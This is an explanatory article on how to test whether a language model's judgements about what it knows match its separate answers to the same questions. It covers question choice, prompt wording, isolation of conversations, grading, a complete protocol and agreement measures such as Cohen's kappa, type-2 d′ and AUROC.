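# Testing whether a language model's "unknown" judgements match its answers

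## The test and the terms it uses

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People use these models to answer factual questions, and they can also ask a model whether it knows a particular fact. The two replies may not agree, and a paired test checks whether they do.

The tester asks the model two questions about the same fact, each in a fresh conversation so that neither reply can influence the other. One is the direct question, which asks for the fact. The other is a meta question, which asks about the direct question, such as "Do you know the answer to this?" The two are called paired prompts. An unknown judgement is a reply to the meta question in which the model says it does not know or cannot answer. The tester can compare this judgement with the model's answer to the direct question.

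Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked a model which type of coal is brown and fibrous, and it correctly answered lignite. In a separate conversation, they put "Do you know the answer?" before the same question, and the model replied that it did not know. They ran both conversations at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next piece of text, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

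The comparison is easiest to interpret with a non-reasoning model, meaning a model, or a mode of one, that replies without first writing out its reasoning. A reasoning model can work out the answer in writing and then judge whether it has one, so the meta question partly becomes the direct question. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, found that one model's judgement grew more certain as it wrote more of its solution.

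### The possible outcomes

If the tester grades the direct answer as right or wrong and the meta question allows only "Yes" or "No", there are four possible outcomes. The judgement is accurate if the model replies "Yes" and answers correctly, or replies "No" and answers wrongly. Fu and colleagues call the error an illusion when the judgement is "Yes" but the separate answer is wrong, and an omission when the judgement is "No" but the separate answer is correct, as in the lignite case.

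The user misses a usable answer when there is an omission and gets a false one when there is an illusion. Developers also want to use a model's judgements about what it knows to decide when it should search for documents or pass a question to a stronger model. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes clinical systems that would refer a case to a clinician on the same basis.

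The model can also abstain from answering the direct question, for example by saying "I don't know". This brings the possible combinations of judgement and outcome to six. A judgement can match correctness, behaviour or both. It matches correctness if "Yes" goes with a correct answer and "No" with an incorrect answer or an abstention. It matches behaviour if "Yes" goes with an attempt at an answer and "No" with an abstention.

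| Judgement | Result of the direct question | Matches correctness | Matches behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Correct answer | Yes | Yes |
| "Yes" | Wrong answer (illusion) | No | Yes |
| "Yes" | Abstention | No | No |
| "No" | Correct answer (omission) | No | No |
| "No" | Wrong answer | Yes | No |
| "No" | Abstention | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns differ only where the answer is wrong. For example, a model might reply "No" to the meta question but confidently name the wrong city in the other conversation. The "No" is accurate, because the model had no correct answer to give, but the model still answered as if it had one. A researcher who scores correctness will count this pair as a success, and one who scores consistency will count it as a failure. A figure of 60% agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the two was scored.

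Results from Park and colleagues illustrate how far the two scores can diverge. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers. The model replied "No" to the meta question for about 64% of the questions. The researchers then dropped the meta question and told the model, in the direct question, to return "I don't know" if it did not know. Their published figures imply that it did so for only about 11% of the questions. The judgement matched correctness in 61.65% of cases, but it matched both correctness and the model's use of "I don't know" in only 34.93%. So for more than a quarter of the questions, the judgement matched correctness but not the model's use of "I don't know". Some of this gap may come from the wording, because the meta prompt asked for a "No" if the model was unsure or did not know, and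 the other prompt mentioned only not knowing.

The table treats an abstention as the absence of a correct answer, which is a simplification. Qwen2.5 1.5B, a smaller model in the same family, answered 42.86% of the questions correctly under the plain prompt and 38.21% once the prompt allowed "I don't know", so it probably abstained on some questions that it would otherwise have got right. A tester has to require an answer to find out whether the model knew it.

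### What counts as knowing

All of these outcomes depend on the paired test's working rule, which is that a model knows an answer if it produces a correct one under stated conditions. These include the wording of the prompt, how the software picks each piece of text from the model's probabilities, and the grading method. Fu and colleagues, for instance, grade the greedy answer, which the software builds by taking the most probable piece each time.

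Counting a model's failure to produce the correct answer as ignorance is a convention. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) adopts it for practical purposes, while treating "not generated" and "not known" as distinct ideas. The paper's experiments also show that the results depend on how many answers are sampled and how they are graded. The researchers drew five answers to each question from Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, and used another language model to grade them. On HaluEval, a set of questions for studying false answers, the model was never right on about 48% of the questions, always right on about 12%, and right some of the time on the remaining 40%. A test that took a single answer would have classified each question in that last group as known or unknown partly by chance. When the researchers instead required an exact match with the reference answer, the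 share of questions on which the model was never right rose to about 67%.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses a less strict standard, counting knowledge as accessible if at least one rewording of the question produces a correct answer. Among questions that a model answered correctly under some wordings and wrongly under others, the median share of rewordings that produced a correct answer was only 17% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. A test that used one wording would score most of those questions as unknown.

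A model may even pick out an answer that it almost never produces. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases in which a model failed to generate the correct answer in 1,000 attempts but still ranked it above every incorrect candidate. If such a model replied "No" to the meta question, its judgement would be accurate under the working rule but mistaken under a rule based on ranking. The working rule has the advantage that it concerns the answer a user would receive, but whether something counts as an omission always depends on the conditions chosen.

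### Monitoring and control

Psychologists studied people's judgements about their own knowledge long before language models existed. Nelson and Narens (1990) divided thinking into an object level, which does a task, and a meta level, which oversees it. The meta level monitors the object level by receiving information about the task, and controls it by changing what it does. A quick feeling of knowing, for example, can determine whether a person starts searching memory at all, as *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) explains in its account of the theory.

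In a paired test, the meta question measures monitoring, and abstaining from the direct question is a form of control. Scoring the meta answers against correctness tests how good the monitoring is, and scoring them against behaviour tests whether control matches it. Monitoring and control can each exist without the other. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) describes systems that receive information about their own accuracy but don't adjust what they do, and systems that apply a blanket policy without telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. A model that abstained from every question would be in the second group.

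The parallel with people is loose in one respect, because someone who feels that she does not know a name still has that feeling when she decides whether to try. The conversation that contains the direct question does not include the "No" from the other conversation, so a model that answers anyway has no earlier decision to follow. The mismatch shows that two prompts produced incompatible behaviour from one model, but explaining it requires further experiments. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) kept the steps together in their work with people. Participants answered each question and then decided whether to volunteer or withhold the answer, and the researchers measured how well those decisions tracked accuracy.

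Much of the literature calls all of this metacognition. Liu and colleagues found no agreed definition of the term for language models, and many papers use it for any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its output. Fu and colleagues call a model's feeling of knowing "functional" to avoid implying that the model experiences anything. Similarly, "unknown judgement" refers only to a reply that researchers can compare with another reply.

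### Where the test came from

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues did much of the early work at the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. For each training question they drew 30 answers at temperature 1, where the software picks each piece of text at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. They then trained an additional output of the model, called a value head, to predict the proportion of correct answers. The value head gives a number for each question, whereas a paired test uses a statement in words. The researchers also tried asking "With what confidence could you answer this question?" and training the model to reply with a percentage, but they set this version aside after early experiments showed no major gains.

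The value head worked well on the kind of question it was trained on. When trained only on TriviaQA, the value head of a 52-billion-parameter model gave a higher score to a question the model usually got right than to one it usually got wrong about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On unfamiliar tasks, this figure ranged from 61% on completing story passages and 62% on school mathematics problems to 93% on arithmetic. The score also depended on the prompt. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

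Kadavath and colleagues saw two difficulties that also affect paired tests. First, a correct answer may be luck. If someone asks for a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that names numbers at random will be right about three times in four. Second, a model might learn only how hard questions are in general, and nothing about its own knowledge. To check this, they compared two models of equal size trained on different text, using only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only it got right and 0.408 on those that only the other got right. The corresponding averages for the second model were 0.477 and 0.409. These differences are in the direction expected if the models had some self-knowledge, but they are small, and general difficulty could still account for much of the score.

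*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studied whether models recognise questions that nobody can answer. The researchers collected 1,032 of these questions, such as "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?", and added 2,337 answerable ones to make a dataset called SelfAware. To identify replies that flagged a question as unanswerable, a program compared each reply with a list of sentences that express uncertainty. The researchers then calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model flagged with the share of its flags that were right. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 75.47% on a sample of 100 questions, and two human volunteers averaged 84.93% on a sample of the same size.

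This task differs from a paired test. If nobody can answer a question, no separate answer can contradict the model's judgement, and an omission cannot occur. The answerable questions do not provide a paired test either, since Yin and colleagues assumed that the models knew the answers because Wikipedia contains them. GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of these questions correctly. If a model expressed uncertainty about a question that it would have got wrong, its judgement was correct, but the scoring counted its reply as a mistake.

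## Writing the paired prompts

A tester has to choose the questions, write the prompts, keep the two conversations separate, hold the model's settings constant, grade the answers and repeat the test. A mistake at any step can create a false mismatch between the model's "unknown" judgements and its answers, or hide a real one.

### Choosing the questions

The test needs some questions that the model gets right and some that it gets wrong, because omissions can occur only when it answers correctly and illusions only when it answers incorrectly.

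Park and colleagues chose TriviaQA because questions such as "Which city does David Soul come from?" require little reasoning, so a wrong answer is more likely to reflect missing knowledge than a reasoning error. But these questions can be too easy for stronger models. The Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters answered between 36% and 50% of them correctly, while three commercial models answered between 85% and 93% correctly. One of those three, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, also replied "Yes" to the meta question about 96% of the time. At that rate, 1,000 questions would yield fewer than 40 unknown judgements, and an estimate of the share that were omissions could be off by about 16 percentage points in either direction.

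Harder questions produce more wrong answers but also require reasoning. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of tests of models' awareness of themselves and their surroundings, includes a "knowledge boundary" task with 453 expert-level questions. These are all 198 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 255 from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects. The researchers combined the two sets because models tend to be confident on the first and unconfident on the second.

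Park and colleagues point out that whether a model can solve a physics problem may become clear only during the attempt. The two prompts may also be treated unequally. Even a non-reasoning model can write out some working when answering a hard direct question, but not if the meta prompt allows only "Yes" or "No". The test would then compare a judgement made without working to an answer made with it, and an omission might show only that the model could not predict the result of its working.

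Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but a model can guess the right answer. A model that knew none of the answers to 100 four-option questions, and replied "No" to every meta question, would still guess about 25 correctly, and the tester would wrongly record these as omissions. Asking again with the options in a different order would expose many of these guesses. The tester also needs to show the options in both prompts or in neither, since recognising an answer in a list is easier than recalling it. Open questions avoid both problems but take more work to grade.

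Using more than one set of questions also helps. A model could learn that it usually does well on questions about actors and badly on questions about history, and base its "Yes" or "No" on the topic alone. Park and colleagues added three other question sets partly to check for such shortcuts. Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 43% of the questions correctly in one of these sets and 19% in another, so the tester should report each set separately.

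### Questions the model cannot know

Some testers add questions that the model should have no way of answering. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) built EHQ-3000, a set of 3,000 questions with 750 in each of four categories. They put the questions directly to the models and classified the replies. This was not a paired test, but a tester could make it one by adding a meta question to each item. The last column of the table gives, across the 14 models in their main analysis, the share of replies that contained a correct answer with no expression of doubt.

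| Category | What the questions ask about | Correct answers without a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated entities | Invented people, organisations, places, scientific concepts and works | None possible |
| Post-cutoff events | Events after the model's training data ends | 4.8% |
| Obscure facts | Real but rarely mentioned facts, each with a source | 23.6% |
| Withheld text | A value that the researchers removed from a document they supplied | None possible |

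A tester should not assume that a model doesn't know an obscure fact. The models answered almost a quarter of the obscure questions correctly and without hedging, so a tester who had labelled all of these questions "unknown" in advance would have counted many accurate "Yes" judgements as mistakes. These questions belong in the main test, where the direct answer shows whether the model knew.

Writing questions about recent events requires knowing when the model's training data ends, which the developer may not disclose. For DeepSeek V4, Şenol and colleagues had to use 31 January 2026 as a conservative latest date for the end of the training data. They also recorded when each claim became true, separately from the source's publication date, because an article can appear long after the event it describes. These questions become unusable as developers train new models on newer text.

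Questions about fabricated entities stay unanswerable for longer, as long as the tester checks that no real person or place has the invented name. A "Yes" to one of these questions is always an illusion. With withheld text, the tester can put the missing value back and ask again as a control. When Şenol and colleagues did this, the models found the value almost every time, so trouble reading the document probably didn't cause their failures on the original questions.

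A model's result in one category may not predict its result in another. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth of the 14 models on fabricated entities but first on withheld text, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on fabricated entities and eleventh on withheld text. The rankings used an overall score that combined caution, avoidance of false claims and the accuracy of stated confidence. Noticing a gap in a document may be a different skill from noticing a gap in one's own knowledge, and a tester who pools the categories would miss the difference.

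### Wording the prompts

Park and colleagues used the following three prompts, each followed by the question itself.

| Prompt | Instruction to the model | How they treated the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | "Answer the following question with keywords." | Correct or incorrect |
| Meta question | "Do you know the answer to the following question?" The model must return "Yes" if it knows and is sure, and "No" if it does not know or is uncertain. | "Yes" or "No" |
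| Single prompt | The direct instruction, plus: "If you don't know the answer, just return 'I don't know'." | "I don't know" counts as "No", and any other reply as "Yes" |

The meta prompt is meant to test what the model knows, but it also sets how sure the model must be before it replies "Yes". Suppose a model can answer a certain group of questions correctly 60% of the time, and its judgements reflect this. It is uncertain about each question, so it follows the instruction and replies "No". In the other conversation it answers 60% of them correctly, and the tester records each correct answer as an omission, even though the model followed the prompt and its judgement was well informed.

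The prompt does not specify how confident the model must be to answer "Yes", so two models with the same knowledge could apply different thresholds. In Li and colleagues' example of their task, the meta question is "Do you think you know how to solve this problem?" The model may reply only "Yes" or "No" and gets no instruction about uncertainty. A tester can instead state a threshold, for example by asking for a "Yes" if the model is more likely than not to answer correctly. Running this version and a stricter one on the same questions would show how many of the "No" replies depend on the threshold rather than on other effects of rewording.

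The single prompt does not mention uncertainty, so the difference in instructions causes some of its disagreement with the meta prompt. It also lets the model abstain, so it can't replace the direct question. It works better as a third condition, which shows how the model behaves when it has that option. The direct prompt should ask for a best answer even if the model is unsure.

The meta prompt must also restrict the form of the reply, for example to "Yes" or "No". Park and colleagues did not do this in their worked examples, which include the lignite case. In another case, the model replied that it did not know when asked the question directly, but gave a detailed and false answer to the meta version. It had apparently treated the meta question as a polite request for the answer, as a person might treat "Do you know the time?"

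Asking for a number instead of "Yes" or "No" can create a different ambiguity. Şenol and colleagues asked models for a confidence score from 0 to 100 after each answer and told them to report 0 if they had given no factual answer. The share of abstentions followed by a 0 ranged from 6.9% to 79.6% across models. Some models gave high scores after abstaining, which may have expressed confidence in the decision to abstain. Testers should therefore ask for the probability that the model's answer to the question would be correct, rather than only how confident it is.

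### Keeping the conversations apart

If the model can see its answer when it receives the meta question, its judgement is a review of that answer rather than the forecast a paired test requires. A model that has just written "lignite", for example, can read the word and judge whether it looks right. The model may also defend what it has already written. Omissions would probably become rare, because a model is unlikely to give an answer and then deny knowing one. Park and colleagues used independent conversations to prevent this kind of self-confirmation.

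Asking the model to review its answer is a legitimate test of a different ability. Li and colleagues test this in a separate task, using the same 453 questions. The model answers a question and then, with its reasoning still in its context, states its confidence in the answer.

It is less clear which version they ran for the knowledge-boundary task. Their overview table presents it as two rounds, and the second-round question refers to "this problem" without repeating it, which suggests that the first round is still visible. In the appendix, they first call the self-assessment a "separate conversational turn", which could still mean one conversation, but then describe "a separate dialogue" in which the model sees the question again. They explain that the separation is meant to keep the previous answer from influencing the judgement.

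That purpose and the repeated question suggest that they used separate conversations, but the descriptions conflict, so the benchmark's code is worth checking before comparing its scores with those of a paired test. If the models could see their answers, a high score would show that they are good at reviewing their answers, but it would be little evidence of whether they can predict them.

One question can affect the answer to another even in separate conversations, because some services carry memories between them. Putting several questions into one prompt also lets each reply affect those that follow. With search tools, a model could correctly reply that it does not know something, then look up the answer when asked the direct question. Şenol and colleagues switched off conversation history, document retrieval and tools for every request.

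### Fixing the model's settings

A model may do hidden reasoning before it replies, even if the tester has asked for a non-reasoning mode. Şenol and colleagues could turn off tools with a request setting, but they had no equally dependable way to turn off reasoning, so they checked the replies for it. Companies that host models report how many tokens, or pieces of text, each reply used, and many count reasoning tokens separately. The researchers rejected any reply with a reported reasoning count above zero, without storing, relabelling or scoring it, and dropped any model that systematically produced such replies. They began with 21 models, each accessed through a particular provider, and 15 completed the test. The other six failed checks on the provider, the model's identity, reasoning tokens or reliability.

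This rule depends on the provider reporting honestly and completely. It also misses reasoning that the model writes in the visible reply, and a limit of 512 tokens per answer left plenty of room for that. A tester should therefore ask for an answer of a few words and reject any reply that works through the problem first. If a model reasons on only some of the questions, it is safer to exclude the model than to remove just those replies, because those questions may well be the harder ones and removing them could bias the sample.

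Other studies are less strict, which limits what they show about non-reasoning models. Park and colleagues give the exact versions of the commercial models they tested but not the reasoning settings. Li and colleagues tested both reasoning and non-reasoning models and set the reasoning effort to medium where they could. It is better to look at the non-reasoning models' scores separately.

The temperature should be the same for both prompts, and low enough that random sampling does not create mismatches. Li and colleagues used a temperature of 0 for non-reasoning models on this task and 0.7 on tasks that did not test knowledge.

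A limit on reply length can also distort the results. Şenol and colleagues found that about a third of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped in the middle of a sentence. Depending on how they treated these answers, the model could have ranked anywhere from sixth to fifteenth, so they left it out of the main analysis. To find incomplete answers, they looked for replies that used up the token limit or ended on a word such as "the", an open bracket or an unclosed quotation mark. In a paired test, if the tester marks an incomplete answer as wrong, an accurate "Yes" can look like an illusion. If a technical fault causes an empty reply, the tester should send the prompt again rather than count the reply as an abstention.

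### Grading the answers

A grader that is too strict marks correct answers as wrong, which hides real omissions and creates false illusions. If the grader is too lenient, it accepts wrong answers, so it hides real illusions and creates false omissions.

Exact matching is usually too strict. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* compared three automatic graders with one human annotator, using 500 answers to 100 questions from HaluEval and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The first grader required an exact match with the reference answer. The second used ROUGE, which measures how much wording two texts share, and accepted answers above a chosen score. The third was another language model, which judged whether the answer meant the same thing as the reference.

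| Grader | Agreement with the annotator on HaluEval | Agreement with the annotator on MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 63.2% | 71.2% |
| Shared wording (ROUGE) | 82.4% | 83.8% |
| Language model | 93.4% | 93.8% |

The researchers chose the ROUGE cut-off that agreed best with the annotator, so the ROUGE grader might do worse on new questions. On HaluEval, the language-model grader could read a paragraph containing the relevant facts, but it still disagreed with the annotator on about one answer in 15. If a model makes few unknown judgements, errors at that rate could account for a noticeable share of its apparent omissions.

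Keyword matching can accept wrong answers. Park and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 1.5B about invented events before it had seen any text about them, and their grader marked 1.45% of its answers as correct. They attribute this to reference answers that contained common words. A tester can also use questions about invented events to estimate how often the grader accepts a wrong answer.

Each question needs a list of acceptable aliases, such as a person's birth name and stage name. Şenol and colleagues used such lists and matched numbers strictly. But aliases need checking against the question. "Brown coal" is another name for lignite, but it is a poor answer to a question that asks which type of coal is brown and fibrous.

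The tester needs a rule for grading partial answers before the test begins. If the question asks for a city and the model names the right country, the tester could mark the answer as wrong or put it in a separate category. The separate category is more informative, because the tester can calculate the results both with and without credit for partial answers. If the number of omissions changes a lot between the two calculations, the finding depends on the grading rule.

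Hedged replies, such as "I'm not certain, but possibly lignite", are harder to classify. Şenol and colleagues sorted replies into abstentions, hedged answers, correct answers without a hedge and wrong answers without a hedge. This suits a study of caution, but it does not record whether a hedged answer was correct, which is needed to identify omissions in a paired test. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* records separately whether an answer is correct and whether it expresses uncertainty. Under that scheme, the reply about lignite is both correct and hedged. If the model had also replied "No" to the meta question, the pair would count as an omission, but a milder one than if it had answered without a hedge.

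People should check a sample of the grades. Şenol and colleagues had two people independently classify 560 replies without seeing the model's name or the automatic label, and the two disagreed on only 25. Comparing their labels with the automatic ones showed that the automatic labels exaggerated the differences between models. In a paired test, the graders should not see the reply to the meta question either, because a "No" might make them more likely to mark a doubtful answer as wrong.

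### Repeating the test

A temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical replies, so Li and colleagues ran each question five times and averaged the results. With 453 questions and two prompts, that makes 4,530 replies, the number of samples they list for the task.

Repeating a prompt at temperature 0 mostly shows how steady the service is. To find out how often a model can produce the correct answer, the tester needs a higher temperature. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* used a temperature of 0.7 and changed the three example questions before each prompt. It included examples because the model had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

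Five repeats of one question are less informative than five different questions because the repeats all depend on the same fact. The third direct answer also has no natural link to the third meta reply, since they come from separate conversations. The tester should therefore calculate the share of correct answers and the share of "No" replies for each question before comparing them.

### A complete protocol

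This protocol is for a non-reasoning model and short factual questions. The sample sizes and cut-offs are suggestions that a tester can adjust after a pilot.

1. **Set up the model.** Record its full version name, the provider and the date. Choose the non-reasoning mode and switch off tools, search, memory and conversation history.

2. **Collect the questions.** Take at least 1,000 open questions from two or more collections. Write down the reference answer and acceptable aliases for each, along with a rule for partial answers. Prepare 200 more questions about invented people and places, search for the names to make sure that they are not real, and keep these questions separate from the rest.

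3. **Run a pilot.** Try 100 questions that will not appear in the main test. Change the difficulty if the model answers fewer than 30% or more than 70% correctly, or if it replies "No" to fewer than 10%. With 1,000 questions, a 10% rate gives 100 unknown judgements, enough to estimate the share of omissions among them to within about 10 percentage points.

4. **Write the direct prompt.** For example: "Answer the following question in a few words. Give your best answer even if you are unsure."

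5. **Write the meta prompt.** For example: "Do you know the answer to the following question? Reply 'Yes' if you would more likely than not answer it correctly, and 'No' otherwise. Do not give the answer." Prepare a second version that requires the model to be sure before it replies "Yes".

6. **Add a prompt that permits abstention.** Use the direct instruction without the request for a best answer, and tell the model to reply "I don't know" if it does not know. The results will show whether the judgement matches behaviour as well as correctness.

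7. **Send every prompt in a new conversation.** Include one question per conversation, keep any background instructions the same and send the prompts in random order. Set the temperature to 0 and leave room for a complete reply.

8. **Save the full record.** Keep each prompt, reply and token count. If the provider supplies the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", save those too.

9. **Check the replies before grading.** Reject any that used reasoning tokens or that worked through the problem in writing. Retry empty and incomplete replies up to five times. If a valid reply is still missing, remove the pair and count it as missing. Exclude the model if more than 1% of its replies involved reasoning.

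10. **Grade the direct answers without looking at the meta replies.** Mark each answer as correct, partly correct, wrong or absent. Record separately whether the model hedged.

11. **Test the grader.** Ask two people to grade the same 200 replies independently and compare their grades with the automatic ones. Then run the grader on the answers to the invented questions, where every "correct" grade is an error.

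12. **Repeat the test.** Run all the prompts five times at temperature 0 and five times at 0.7, and average the results for each question.

13. **Report the counts.** Give the number of pairs for every combination of judgement and outcome, separately for each question collection and each version of the meta prompt. Include the number of pairs removed and the reason for each removal.

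## Measuring agreement

Once the tester has a "Yes" or "No" and a graded answer for every question, the results fit into a table of four counts. The usual measures of agreement all come from those counts.

| | Direct answer correct | Direct answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to the meta question | a | b (illusions) |
| "No" to the meta question | c (omissions) | d |

An abstention from the direct question goes in the "wrong" column, and the tester should state how many there were.

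Suppose two models each answer 200 questions. Model A has a = 90, b = 30, c = 20 and d = 60. Model B has a = 173, b = 17, c = 7 and d = 3.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (a + c) / 200 | 55% | 90% |
| "Yes" rate | (a + b) / 200 | 60% | 95% |
| Raw agreement | (a + d) / 200 | 75% | 88% |
| Omission share | c / (c + d) | 25% | 70% |
| Illusion share | b / (a + b) | 25% | 9% |
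| Hit rate | a / (a + c) | 82% | 96% |
| False-alarm rate | b / (b + d) | 33% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | see below | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Type-2 d′ | z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) | 1.34 | 0.73 |

Raw agreement is the share of questions that the model either claimed to know and answered correctly or called unknown and answered wrongly. The omission share is the share of correct answers among questions the model called unknown, and the illusion share is the share of wrong answers among those it claimed to know. Park and colleagues call these two the No Failure Ratio and the Yes Failure Ratio. A hit is a "Yes" on a question the model answered correctly, and a false alarm is a "Yes" on one it answered wrongly.

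Model B has higher raw agreement than Model A, but its judgements are less informative. It replied "Yes" to 96% of the questions it got right and to 85% of those it got wrong, so a "Yes" barely changes what a user should expect. For Model A, the figures are 82% and 33%.

Seven of Model B's ten unknown judgements were omissions, but those seven are only 4% of the 180 questions it answered correctly. Model A's 20 omissions are 18% of its correct answers. Model B therefore labels fewer of its correct answers unknown than Model A does, even though its "No" is much less reliable than Model A's.

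### The base-rate problem

Raw agreement depends on three things at once:

raw agreement = accuracy × hit rate + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

If a model replies "Yes" to everything, its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%, and the formula reduces to its accuracy. A model that answers 90% of the questions correctly would get 90% raw agreement this way, which is higher than Model B's 88%. On very hard questions, a model that answers only 5% correctly would get 95% raw agreement by always replying "No".

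This happens with real models too. By Park and colleagues' figures, all three commercial models they tested had lower raw agreement than they would have had by always replying "Yes".

The knowledge-boundary score in AwarenessBench is raw agreement, so it has the same weakness. Li and colleagues count the questions that a model judged itself able to answer and got right, add those that it judged itself unable to answer and got wrong, then divide by the total. The questions are at expert level, so a weak model can do well by always replying "No". At 20% accuracy, it would score 80 out of 100 without distinguishing any question from any other. Random "Yes" and "No" replies would score about 50, so a model needs to beat the better of the two constant replies, not just a random baseline.

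Mixing two question sets can also inflate measures of agreement. Suppose a model answers 140 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions correctly but only 25 of the 255 from Humanity's Last Exam, and replies "Yes" to every question in the first set and "No" to every question in the second. Its raw agreement would be 82% and its d′ would be 1.87, higher than Model A's, although within each set its replies contain no information about which answers are right. Correcting for response bias does not remove this effect, which is another reason to report each set separately.

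The omission share also depends on accuracy. If a model's judgements were unrelated to its answers, the share of correct answers among its "No" replies would equal its accuracy, so the omission share should be compared with that figure. Model A has an omission share of 25% and an accuracy of 55%, while Model B has an omission share of 70% and an accuracy of 90%. If Model A took an easier test and got 180 of 200 questions right, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, its omission share would rise from 25% to a little over 70%, about the same as Model B's, even though its judgements would separate right answers from wrong ones only as well as before.

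### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that would occur by chance, given the model's accuracy and its "Yes" rate.

expected agreement = "Yes" rate × accuracy + "No" rate × (1 − accuracy)

kappa = (raw agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For Model A, the expected agreement is 0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.51. Its observed agreement is 0.75, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.49. Model B has an expected agreement of 0.86 and an observed agreement of 0.88, so its kappa is only 0.14. A model that always gives the same reply gets a kappa of 0.

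Kappa is a good check on high raw agreement, but it does not make models with different accuracy comparable. In the easier-test example, Model A's kappa falls from 0.49 to about 0.31. Psychologists have had the same problem with two older measures of association, phi (the ordinary correlation between accuracy and confidence when each is coded as 0 or 1) and gamma (a rank correlation). Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain that both change with a person's general tendency to report high or low confidence. If someone is too modest to report high confidence on any question, neither measure can show whether they could tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

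### Type-2 d′

Signal detection theory, which researchers developed to study perception, is meant to separate the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say "yes". Suppose the model has an internal signal for each question that tends to be stronger when it will answer correctly, and that it replies "Yes" when the signal passes a threshold. The signals for correctly answered questions form one bell curve, and those for wrongly answered questions form another. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and response bias is the position of the threshold.

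The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half of the curve lies below the centre, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. Applying z to the hit rate and the false-alarm rate shows where the threshold lies relative to each curve, and subtracting one from the other gives the distance between the curves:

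type-2 d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The value is 0.91 − (−0.43) = 1.34 for Model A and 1.76 − 1.04 = 0.73 for Model B. A "type 2" judgement is about the model's own answer, while a type-1 judgement is about the outside world. As a rough guide, Park and colleagues treat 0 as chance, 0.5 as low, 1.0 as moderate and 2.5 or more as near-perfect.

If both bell curves have the same width, moving the threshold changes the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but not d′, which is why Park and colleagues use d′ to control for response bias. But Fleming and Lau warn that this assumption usually fails for type-2 judgements, where the two curves tend to differ in width and are not properly bell-shaped. Simulations have shown that type-2 d′ changes with bias as a result.

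In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The confidence signal was the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens in its answer. Cacioli plotted z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) at several thresholds. Equal widths would give a slope of 1, but the slopes on TriviaQA ranged from 0.78 for a Mistral model to 1.18 for a Llama model. From the published values for Mistral, a single-threshold d′ would be about 1.29 at a false-alarm rate of 10% and about 0.72 at 90%, so the same signal would look almost twice as informative at the stricter threshold.

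A reply to a meta question may not behave like an answer's log-probability, but the example shows why it is risky to compare a cautious model with one that nearly always replies "Yes". If the line for Model B also had a slope of 0.78, its d′ would be about 1.05 at Model A's false-alarm rate. That is still lower than Model A's 1.34, but the gap would be about half as large. Type-2 d′ is much less sensitive to bias than raw agreement, but it should still appear beside the "Yes" rate.

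### Using probabilities instead of "Yes" and "No"

A "Yes" does not show how close the model came to replying "No". If the tester can see the probabilities of the two words, Park and colleagues' formula gives a continuous score for each question:

D = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The division removes the probability that the model gave to other words. If those words had most of the probability, D is based on only a small share of it, and the tester should change the prompt so that the model reliably starts with one of the two words. The tester should also add the probabilities of trivial variants such as "Yes" and "yes".

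The usual score for D is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The tester plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold on D. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got right has a higher D than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose D is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for three questions that a model answered correctly, and 0.6 and 0.2 for two that it answered wrongly. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher score in all except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half.

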